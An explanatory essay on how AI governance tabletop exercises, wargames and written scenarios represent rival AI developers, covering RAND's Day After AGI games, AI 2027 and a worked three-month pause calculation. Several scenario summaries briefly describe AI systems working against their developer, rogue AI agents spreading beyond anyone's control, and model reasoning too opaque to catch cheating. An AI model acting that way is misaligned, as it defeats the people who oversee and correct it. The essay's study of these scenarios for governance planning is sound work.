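# Modelling competitor AI developers in tabletop exercises and scenario planning for AI governance

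## What tabletop exercises and scenarios are, and why rivals matter in them

A tabletop exercise is a guided session in which people take roles in an imagined situation and decide, turn by turn, what their role would do. Armies, emergency services and companies use such exercises to rehearse crises and find weak points in their plans. People who work on AI governance, meaning how governments and companies should steer AI development, use both tabletop exercises and scenarios to think through what might happen as AI systems become very capable. A scenario is a written account of one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the one its author expects.

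A lot depends on rivals in both tabletop exercises and scenarios. A rival is any developer or government competing with the actor the exercise is meant to inform. If that actor is a frontier developer (a company or state programme building AI at or near the best existing level), its rivals are the other frontier developers and perhaps a foreign government. Whether it can slow down or sign an agreement without falling too far behind depends on what its rivals do next. Nobody in the room knows that, so the designer of the exercise has to decide how to represent the rivals' behaviour.

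### How an exercise runs

Before play starts, each player gets a role brief, a sheet setting out who they are, what they want, what they have and what they know. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes AI games that had been in development for two years. Each game lasted four to eight turns, and each turn stood for one or two years. The players negotiated with each other and then chose private and public actions, so a chief executive could announce a safety agreement and start a secret project in the same turn. The facilitator, who runs the exercise, then worked out the results, sometimes using a random number generator, and opened the next turn with a "world update".

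Players had to pursue their role's goals within real-world limits, but without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. In one game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and newspaper reports that somebody had built AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Sources in the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the system was safe.

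Adjudication means deciding what results from the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four kinds: free, in which the adjudicators use their judgement; rigid, in which they apply fixed rules and data; semi-rigid, in which they can overrule what the rules produce; and consensual, in which they and the players agree on the result.

The organisers can also move events forward with an inject, a piece of news they give the players during the exercise. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US emergency management agency FEMA, mentions injects in the form of written messages, simulated telephone calls and videotapes. In FEMA's basic tabletop, the situation stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems; in the more advanced kind, pre-scripted messages change it during play. Organisers commonly use injects to introduce a rival's actions.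 For example, they might hand over a note saying that a competitor has released a stronger model, a choice they made for the competitor before the exercise began.

After the game, the group holds a discussion, or debrief. In the games that Avin and colleagues ran, the facilitator revealed what had stayed secret, and the players judged how well they had served their roles and disputed any rulings they thought wrong. The debrief is important with free adjudication because, until then, the facilitator has decided everything based on a private theory of how the world works.

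A written scenario has no players. Its author picks every actor's moves, and no rival can surprise the author by answering differently. Among the forms that do have players, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, distinguish three by size. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, people read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do and explain why. Their answers usually have no consequences in the imagined world, so nothing they decide provokes a rival. A tabletop exercise takes longer and does have consequences, though often simple ones that a single facilitator can handle. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week after a year of planning, with a separate group of adjudicators, the "white cell". (FEMA's "full-scale exercise" is something else, a drill in which real crews and equipment may turn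 out.)

"Wargame" is also the name of the whole family of exercises in which opposed sides make decisions that affect each other. NATO requires a wargame to have decisions by players, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback on the results of those decisions. Many events that organisers call tabletop exercises would not meet these requirements because they are closer to structured conversations about a scenario. The British handbook treats opposition as "perhaps the key" characteristic of a wargame. It quotes William McCarty Little, an American naval officer who in 1912 attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", but many exercises about AI have no live opponent.

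### Origins

A Prussian officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised the modern wargame in the 1820s. Scenarios came later, out of the Cold War. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The magazine *strategy+business* traces scenario planning to those stories. RAND also ran political-military wargames in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a scholarly article on those games, argues that emotion is central to decision-making and that rational theories of nuclear deterrence often leave it out. One can make the same criticism of some mathematical models of AI developers.

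Kahn also led the exercise from which the oil company Shell took its scenarios. Two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined it in 1967 at the Hudson Institute, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) recalled that the early scenarios only combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low growth, and that top managers could not use them. So the planners went through the oil-producing countries one by one, asking what each would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. No producer had both ample reserves and ample use for the money.

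Wack's team also wrote a "three-miracles" scenario to show managers how much they took for granted in their usual optimism. In one of the miracles, the producers willingly ran down their reserves to suit their customers and banked the proceeds, even though inflation would erode them. Wack objected that this projected the consuming countries' values onto the producers. This mistake, assuming that a rival thinks as one does and values the same things, is usually called mirror-imaging.

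Retellings have exaggerated Shell's foresight. The 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, about two years too late, and by Wack's account no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months that followed. *Ghost in a Shell* questions Shell's reputation and presents the scenarios partly as tools for influencing governments and finding ways to split the producers. But studying each producer's interests led to an improvement that doesn't depend on this reputation.

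Companies took up wargaming too, with competitors in place of enemies. The UK Ministry of Defence retells the case of FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, which commissioned a game at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. In the game, the FMC team could not get a deal and realised that a different partner would suit the company better. FMC's head made them replay it several times with different assumptions, but the result never changed. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was a bad idea, an employee said it was because the idea had been his.

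The first AI role-plays date from 2017. In July of that year, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran one with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It had three players and "did not end well", according to CSER's project page, *Intelligence Rising*. Avin and colleagues went on to hold more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each, and in 2019 turned the loose early format into a structured game, Intelligence Rising.

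To support their view that role-play suited AI, they drew on earlier writers and listed the conditions that make it worthwhile: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several actors, the available choices are unclear, large organisations may have to work together, big changes are likely, and the decision-makers are in conflict. An exercise without rivals loses most of the interaction and conflict, which removes much of the reason to use role-play rather than an ordinary forecast.

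### What the exercise is for

How good the model of a rival has to be depends on the purpose of the game. The wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, and each requires something different from the rival.

- **Exploring a system.** The organisers want to learn how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. The rival is part of what they want to learn about, so it needs a player who knows the real one. A scripted rival would just hand the experts the designer's opinion.
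- **Comparing conditions.** The organisers vary the circumstances and watch how decisions change. Suppose some groups play with a large lead over the rival and others with a small one. If one rival team happens to be reckless and the other timid, the comparison is spoiled. Consistency matters most here, and a dull scripted rival may serve better than a brilliant human one.
- **Finding new options.** The aim is to get away from the status quo. The rival has to be resourceful enough to punish a bad idea, but it matters less whether it resembles any particular company.
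- **Evaluating choices.** The organisers judge what players do against a standard. A poor rival does the most damage in this case, since a policy that looks excellent against a competitor who never cheats could be a disaster against one who does.

Teaching is a further purpose, and the main one of Intelligence Rising. A plausible rival will usually do for that.

Sponsors do not always know which of these they are asking for. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* gives "How will my adversary react to new technology?" as one example of a question a wargame can help with. It also warns that broad questions tend to produce topics for more analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses. According to the British handbook, a wargame can illustrate that something is plausible but cannot show that it is probable.

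### A worked example: the three-month pause

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer, the leader, is L months ahead of its only rival, meaning that the rival would need L months to reach the leader's current level. Both advance at the same speed. The leader considers stopping all work on more capable systems for three months and spending the time on safety. How much of its lead would remain afterwards depends on what the rival does during the pause.

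| What the rival does | Lead afterwards if L = 6 | Lead afterwards if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Also pauses for three months | 6 months | 1 month |
| Carries on | 3 months | 2 months behind |
| Steals the model on the first day and builds on it | 3 months behind | 3 months behind |
| Attacks, which costs the leader four more months | 1 month behind | 6 months behind |

If the rival works at r times its normal speed during the pause, the leader comes out with a lead of L − 3r months. The first two rows are the cases r = 0, where the rival also pauses, and r = 1, where it carries on as normal. With L = 6 the leader stays ahead unless the rival doubles its speed, but with L = 1 it stays ahead only if the rival drops below a third of its normal speed. So before play begins, designers who assume a six-month lead can make the pause look low-risk under almost any ordinary competition, and designers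 who assume a one-month lead can make it look reckless.

A rival might also announce a pause and secretly keep training. This is defection, which means breaking an agreement that others are keeping. The rival makes the same progress as if it had openly continued, but the leader doesn't find out until it is too late to respond.

Theft works differently because it wipes out the lead whatever its size. If a rival copies the model t months into the pause, the leader's lead by the end of the pause is min(L, t) − 3 months, where min is the smaller of the two numbers. A theft at the start (t = 0) leaves the leader three months behind for both values of L. A theft on the last day (t = 3) brings a rival that was six months back level with the leader, but gains nothing for one that was a month back, since that rival had already overtaken without it. These results rest on the strong assumption that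 the thief has the chips and staff to keep going at full speed.

If an attack costs the leader D months on top of the pause, and the rival keeps working throughout, the leader's remaining lead is L − 3 − D months. The table uses D = 4. If the attacker is a government, the participants also have an international crisis to manage and will probably have stopped tracking the lead.

The rows are not equally likely, and their likelihood depends on L. A rival one month behind has little need to steal or attack, because it can overtake the leader by working through the pause. A rival that is six months behind and afraid of what the leader will do with its next system has much more reason to do either. An exercise leaves out this effect if the rival behaves the same way at every value of L.

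The sums also leave out how much safer the pause's three months of work would make the leader's system, and how much it matters to be first. If the first-mover advantage (what an actor gains by reaching a level of AI before its rivals) is small, coming out two months behind does the leader little harm. If it is large and the rival is less careful, the leader has made its own system safer but let a worse one arrive first. A leader who expects that will be tempted to skip the pause, and a rival who expects the leader to skip it will not slow down either. The result is a race, in which each developer speeds up or spends less on safety because it expects others to get ahead.

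### Four ways to represent the rival

In some exercises, the designers choose the row of the table by scripting the rival's actions. The players learn from an inject that the rival has carried on, which happens in every session, whatever the players do. Written scenarios always work this way, and RAND has used this approach in exercises on AI.

Other organisers have people play the rival, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does in its exercise. The rival team hears about the pause, argues about whether to believe it, and may choose a response that no designer had thought of. But the players may be policy researchers who are guessing at what a chief executive would do.

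Economists and game theorists model the rival with equations. They specify what it gains from being first and what it loses if something goes wrong, and work out which choice serves it best. Readers can then inspect every assumption, including the one that the rival chooses by calculation.

The newest method is to give the role brief to a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, and let it choose the rival's move. The organisers can then run the same pause hundreds of times, with L = 6 and with L = 1, more cheaply than any team of human players could. They still have to find out whether the model's choices resemble those of the company or government it is playing.

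## Which rivals to include and how close to place them

Whichever of the four methods designers choose, they first have to decide which rivals to include and how far behind the leader each one starts. The example of the three-month pause had only one rival. With several, the leader is still ahead after the pause only if L − 3r is above zero for every rival. A leader six months ahead of three companies can still lose first place if a fourth is one month behind and keeps working during the pause.

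The number of rivals also affects the chance of an agreement. Suppose several developers are equally advanced, none will pause unless all the others do, and each rival has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. The pause then goes ahead in 80% of games with one rival, but in only about 41% (0.8⁴) with four. If one rival's agreement makes the others more likely to agree, the figure for four rivals lies between 41% and 80%.

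If a game has one developer far ahead, that developer can pause with little disadvantage and is very unlikely to be overtaken. When several developers are level, no company can safely pause alone, and players will probably spend their time on agreements and how to verify them. *AI 2027* has a single US leader, while another scenario has four close competitors. Any lesson about pausing drawn from either scenario mostly reflects how far apart it places the companies.

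### The case for a short list

Intelligence Rising normally has four teams: two states and two technology companies. Its organisers tried adding other actors in the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that actors with no capacity for advanced AI research, and no authority over it, had very few actions open to them and tended not to change the outcome much. They attributed this to concentration, since a handful of companies have the chips and the researchers, and only the states that govern those companies have much say over them. A typical game also has only enough participants for four teams, with 8 to 12 people in teams of two or three.

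The evidence for this is thin because it comes from the facilitators' recollections, with no count of the games or list of the teams they tried. In a free-form game the facilitator also decides what each move achieves, so small actors will tend to achieve little if the facilitator already thinks they are weak. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a full-scale wargame should probably include many more actors.

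A participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise made a similar argument about the AI systems in the game, replying to another commenter who thought a few factions were too few because the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. The participant said that the top five factions in their game controlled something like 90% of the world's money, AI computing power and access to powerful people. One company's AIs, all working from nearly the same instructions, started as 20% of the world's AIs and at one point made up more than half. On this view, one to four factions are a fair first approximation, alongside many minor ones that can cause trouble but have little power.

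That 90% describes an imagined world on the edge of superintelligence. In reality, the five best-resourced developers probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's compute in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

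| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running at the time. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI.

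The share could rise quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have around 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as an illustration and doubts that chip production could support such growth for long. Still, a cast of five suits a game set in the early 2030s better than one set today.

### Who a short list leaves out

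The five biggest owners of AI compute, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but only Google and Meta are also among the five biggest users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Developers sometimes rent from competitors too, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. A game with only developers and governments leaves out the cloud companies, so none of them can refuse to renew a developer's lease.

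Tabletop exercises usually have no investors. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A company that stops developing new models for three months still has to pay most of its compute bills, and someone has to agree to provide the money. Without investors in the game, the player running the company can promise a pause without getting that agreement.

Leaving out domestic rivals does more damage, I would guess, than either of these omissions.

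In Intelligence Rising, China attacked more often when the race had narrowed to two US companies that were neglecting safety to beat each other. A designer who merges the US companies into one team removes the rivalry that led to those attacks.

Chip makers and smaller states matter most when chip supply is disrupted. In one session of the AI Futures exercise, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing hardware. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, became far more important because a month of its production now equalled a larger share of what remained. In the same session, there was a power struggle inside a US developer, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's instructions. Players can't represent that kind of struggle if the role brief treats the company as one person with one set of aims.

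Open-weight developers publish their trained models for anyone to download and run. Even a developer well behind the leaders can change what a pause achieves, since nobody can recall a model after its release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. GLM's developer therefore needs a seat in a game about cyberattacks, though the facilitator could reasonably play it in a game about who reaches AGI first.

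A fixed list of rivals also goes out of date. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three US champions with a rotating cast of dozens in China, and notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. The game Intelligence Rising took shape in 2019, when DeepMind seemed to be attracting most of the best researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent as typical companies for the game. By December 2026, only Google of the four had a model in the top ten of a leading index.

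A workable compromise is to give seats to the actors who could overtake or stop the leader, and let the facilitator play the others. The drawback is that the facilitator's opinions then determine what the cloud companies, investors and smaller states do.

### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of g points corresponds to roughly 12g/14 months.

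On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The formula converts that five-point lead to 4.3 months, but it lasted only about a week, because OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2 by 17 November. The formula gives the time the frontier has usually taken to gain that many points, not the time a particular rival needs, which may be shorter if its next model is almost ready.

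The rate can also change. The best score in June 2026 was 162.5, so the frontier gained about 11.5 points in the five months to November, or 2.3 a month. At that pace, five points represent only 2.2 months of progress. Two releases are weak evidence of a new trend, but a designer who uses the old one may overestimate the gap by a factor of two.

A high score also doesn't settle how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which top the index. For an exercise set in late 2026, it seems reasonable to start Anthropic and OpenAI level, with Google close behind. A designer who wants some uncertainty can use Epoch's estimates of how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, Bogaart and colleagues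 give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the designer could roll a die to decide which developer is really ahead in the exercise.

### How far behind the Chinese developers are

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed US ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Comparing individual models does not always give an exact lag. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. No US model had exactly that score, but GPT-5.3 Codex reached 156.2 in early February and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 in early March. The lag is therefore between 4.4 months, counting from the March model, and 5.3 months, counting from the February one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through both countries' scores and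 compare those.

The uncertainty in the score is a bigger problem. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7. The first US model to pass 154.7 came out seven months before Kimi K3, and the first to pass 159.7 came out less than three months before it.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models in general have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals nearly seven months. The choice between counting dates and converting points can therefore move a rival by about three months, which is the full length of the pause in the example.

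By the end of 2026 the gap had probably widened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on US technology controls, also gave nine months, up from an earlier three to six. Parekh argues that the gap grew because the US government and US developers moved in November to stop Chinese companies from using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, and training their models on the outputs of US models, all of which they had relied on.

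An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis supports the same conclusion. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the index's top ten places on 8 December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2, whereas the gap in January was 4 points. Part of the change comes from the test itself, because the current version gives more weight to complex tasks for AI agents, where Chinese models are weaker. But in little more than a month, the best US score also rose by 7 points while the best Chinese score rose by 1. Releases were unusually fast in that period, so it is a poor basis for converting the gap into months. Dividing 18 points by the US rate of progress would give a lag of about three months, a third of what the commentators estimate.

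Percentages are a worse way to express the gap because they depend on where the scale starts, so a designer should not put one in a role brief. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the gap between the best US and Chinese models was 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, "the lowest on record". When Kimi K3 came out, its Epoch score was also about 3% below the best US score, and it was four or five months behind. But on the Artificial Analysis index in December, the best Chinese model was 28% below the leader.

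Compute affects how fast a rival can move after the game begins. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

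This affects the theft row of the pause table, which assumed that the thief had enough chips to continue at full speed. A Chinese developer that stole a US model in late 2026 would catch up at once and then probably fall behind again. If it stole the model on the first day of the pause and then worked at half the leader's normal speed, it would end the pause one and a half months ahead instead of three.

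### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these scores are for models that outsiders can test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public but kept Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). A few days earlier, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum computing conjecture from 2008. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) covers the proof and an outside evaluation that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

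The real gap between the leader and a rival is the gap between their public models, plus the leader's unreleased progress, minus the rival's. If the public gap is four months and each side may be holding back up to three months of progress, the real gap could be anywhere from one month to seven. If the rival kept working through the three-month pause, the leader would still be ahead at the end with a seven-month lead but not with a one-month lead.

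A faster pace inside the leading company would change this calculation again. If the leader moves twice as fast as its rival, its lead grows by a month for each month of work, so it can recover the lead lost in a three-month pause within three months of resuming. However, the evaluation compared Anthropic with its own past, and its rivals may have sped up too.

Real developers have to make decisions without knowing how far along their rivals are, and players should have to as well. The facilitator can roll dice before the game to set each company's hidden progress, and tell each team only its own number. A team that wants to know a rival's number will have to spy, negotiate an inspection, or guess.

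## Rivals written into the scenario

When dice determine a rival's hidden progress, an exercise still needs a way to decide what the rival does with it. The simplest is a script that fixes the rival's actions in advance, so every group gets the same news in the same order.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's "Day After" method is older than its work on AI. RAND analysts used it to study nuclear proliferation and then, in 1995, information warfare. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, they ran the information warfare exercise six times in under six months, revising it as they went. The scenario pitted Iran against the United States and its allies in a conflict around the year 2000.

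*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI exercises, which take two hours and need no preparation. Between 10 and 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players assume the rest of the world is much as it is today.

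1. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions.
2. The players discuss what they want to achieve and what the options are, and recommend a course of action to the president.
3. A second briefing moves the story on, usually for the worse.
4. The players advise again and look back at their earlier advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

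Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs, looking for the judgements the advice depended on and the capabilities and plans players wished they had.

No participant plays the rival. The players are advising an absent president, so they don't carry out any actions themselves. The second briefing is prepared before their discussion begins.

This makes the exercises easy to repeat. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 runs in its first year or so, across nine scenarios including Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise. The runs added up to more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to 13 to 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and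 colleagues, 2026), covers 26 games about economic and social disruption.

### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario that deals most directly with a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, the players learn from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is four times what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. In the second turn, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

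The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also debated what was holding US companies back. Many wanted capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

What they advised about China depended heavily on how much they thought it mattered to be first. Those who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help US developers but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up US progress or counter China's. Those who put safety first were prepared to give up some of the US advantage to reach an understanding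 with Beijing. (RAND has separately put the choice between racing and holding back into equations.)

Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. Some definitions require only that an AI can do every intellectual task as well as a person. Others emphasise its ability to become superhuman quickly. A player using the first kind of definition might expect to have years to respond, while one using the second might expect weeks.

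Because the script was fixed, every group faced the same Chinese programme, so differences in their advice can't be the result of one group having met a more aggressive China. But the players brought their own beliefs to the exercise. Believing in first-mover advantage may have made them want to confront China, or people who already wanted to confront China may have found that belief attractive. RAND could test this by telling half the groups in the first briefing that experts expect any lead to disappear within months, and telling the other half that experts expect it to last.

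In Two Moonshots, China never responds to what the players recommend. The news in the second turn comes from a US company, and it is the same whether the players recommended acting against the Chinese programme or making a deal with it. Yet the success of either recommendation depends on China's response. A deal achieves little if China signs it and continues its programme in secret, and a crash programme in the United States may lead China to spend even more.

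How the players find out about the rival also matters, and RAND's accounts differ. Predd and colleagues write that US intelligence reports the programme, whereas Girven writes that China "announces" it. A public announcement could be a bluff or an attempt to attract talent. A plan uncovered by spies is harder to dismiss as a bluff, and suggests that China hoped to avoid a reaction.

### When the rival may be innocent

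In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows whether a rival or someone else is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Players in all four runs discussed who was to blame, and their answers led to incompatible advice. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks.

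A group may blame China in the first turn and recommend mobilising, then learn in the second turn that China was innocent and that its cooperation is needed. Players in every run said at this point that cooperation would be vital and that a back channel to Beijing would be useful. But a group that mobilised gets the same second briefing as one that waited, so the script doesn't address whether anyone in Beijing would respond a week after the United States had mobilised against China.

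The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. These are the exercise's most trustworthy recommendations, because they depend least on how a rival behaves.

Comparing the four groups with each other is riskier. Nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were current or former government officials or staff. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the fourth group were more cautious than the third, it would be unclear whether the players' experience or the revised scenario explained the difference.

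### OpenBrain and DeepCent in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads in the United States, with the other US developers three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, begins about six months behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese government starts to pool the country's AI research and computing power around DeepCent, and in early 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By the autumn, DeepCent is only about two months behind.

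OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest model is working against it, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down. OpenBrain leads DeepCent by two months, so a three-month pause would leave it a month behind if DeepCent kept working. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee presses on because DeepCent is so close. In the other, it slows down, and the US government keeps OpenBrain ahead by giving it the computing power of the trailing US companies. *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, later summed up the outcome as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

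DeepCent keeps developing AI in both endings of *AI 2027*. The branch depends on an American decision, and the scenario never explores what would happen if China responded to the slowdown by slowing down too. It also doesn't show that a real committee would face such a narrow gap, because the date of the theft and how much it helped are assumptions. In the live exercises based on the scenario, people play the Chinese side and can make other choices.

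The assumption of a single dominant US company soon looked doubtful. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* notes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and supposes that this continues through 2027. Its companies respond to competition in different ways. NeuroMorph is quick to copy a competitor's advance. Elaris Labs tries similar techniques but finds that they make its model's reasoning too opaque to catch cheating. It values its reputation for reliability, so it sticks with reasoning that people can read. Executives argue about whether to release a model early to bring in revenue and investment, or to give their engineers more time.

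The rivals in *AI 2040* are far more cooperative. The world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Because *AI 2040* recommends this plan, it needs rivals who go along with it. The scenario is useful for working out what an agreement would need to contain, but it isn't evidence that China or any company would sign one.

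### A set of contrasting scenarios

Another way to deal with uncertainty about rivals is to write several scenarios in which they behave differently. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Policymakers are meant to look for policies that hold up in all of them.

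To choose the scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions. Several concern competitors:

- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all the others?
- Is the leading US developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Have both governments launched big projects (for example, investing more than $10 billion) to beat each other to a decisive advantage?
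- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI?

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

Two of its reasons for discarding combinations are about rivals, and together they remove about a third of the 512 combinations. The team ruled out combinations that pair a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China, unless they also include an international agreement. This leaves 7/8 of the combinations. It also ruled out an arms race between the two governments unless AI has made AI research at least three times faster, which leaves 3/4. Applying both rules leaves 512 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 336 combinations.

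Both rules contain debatable assumptions about rivals. The first rule excludes futures in which a US company is a year ahead of everyone but the US lead over China is under a year, which is impossible. It also excludes every future in which China is far ahead and there is no agreement, because if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, the US lead is negative and therefore under a year. The other rule depends on the assumption that governments won't start an AI arms race until AI greatly speeds up research. In Two Moonshots, China commits $200 billion based on a plan. If the players responded with a large American programme, they would create a world that the Centre's rule excludes unless AI had already sped up research that much.

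Two of the resulting scenarios, Plateau and Big AI, give competitors very different parts.

| Scenario | What companies do | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau, first ending | FrontierAI, the leader, bets on one huge training run and gets a disappointing model. Many smaller companies fold or turn to consulting. | The United States and China stay hostile over trade but lose interest in an AI arms race. |
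| Plateau, second ending | The run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and OmniAI, an open-weight developer, matches its model in four months. | They ignore the danger until hackers exploit OmniAI's model, then ban the open release of large models. |
| Big AI | A few US companies take over the market with closed models. | The United States moves to restrict open models. China lags because it lacks hardware, and Europe stalls. |

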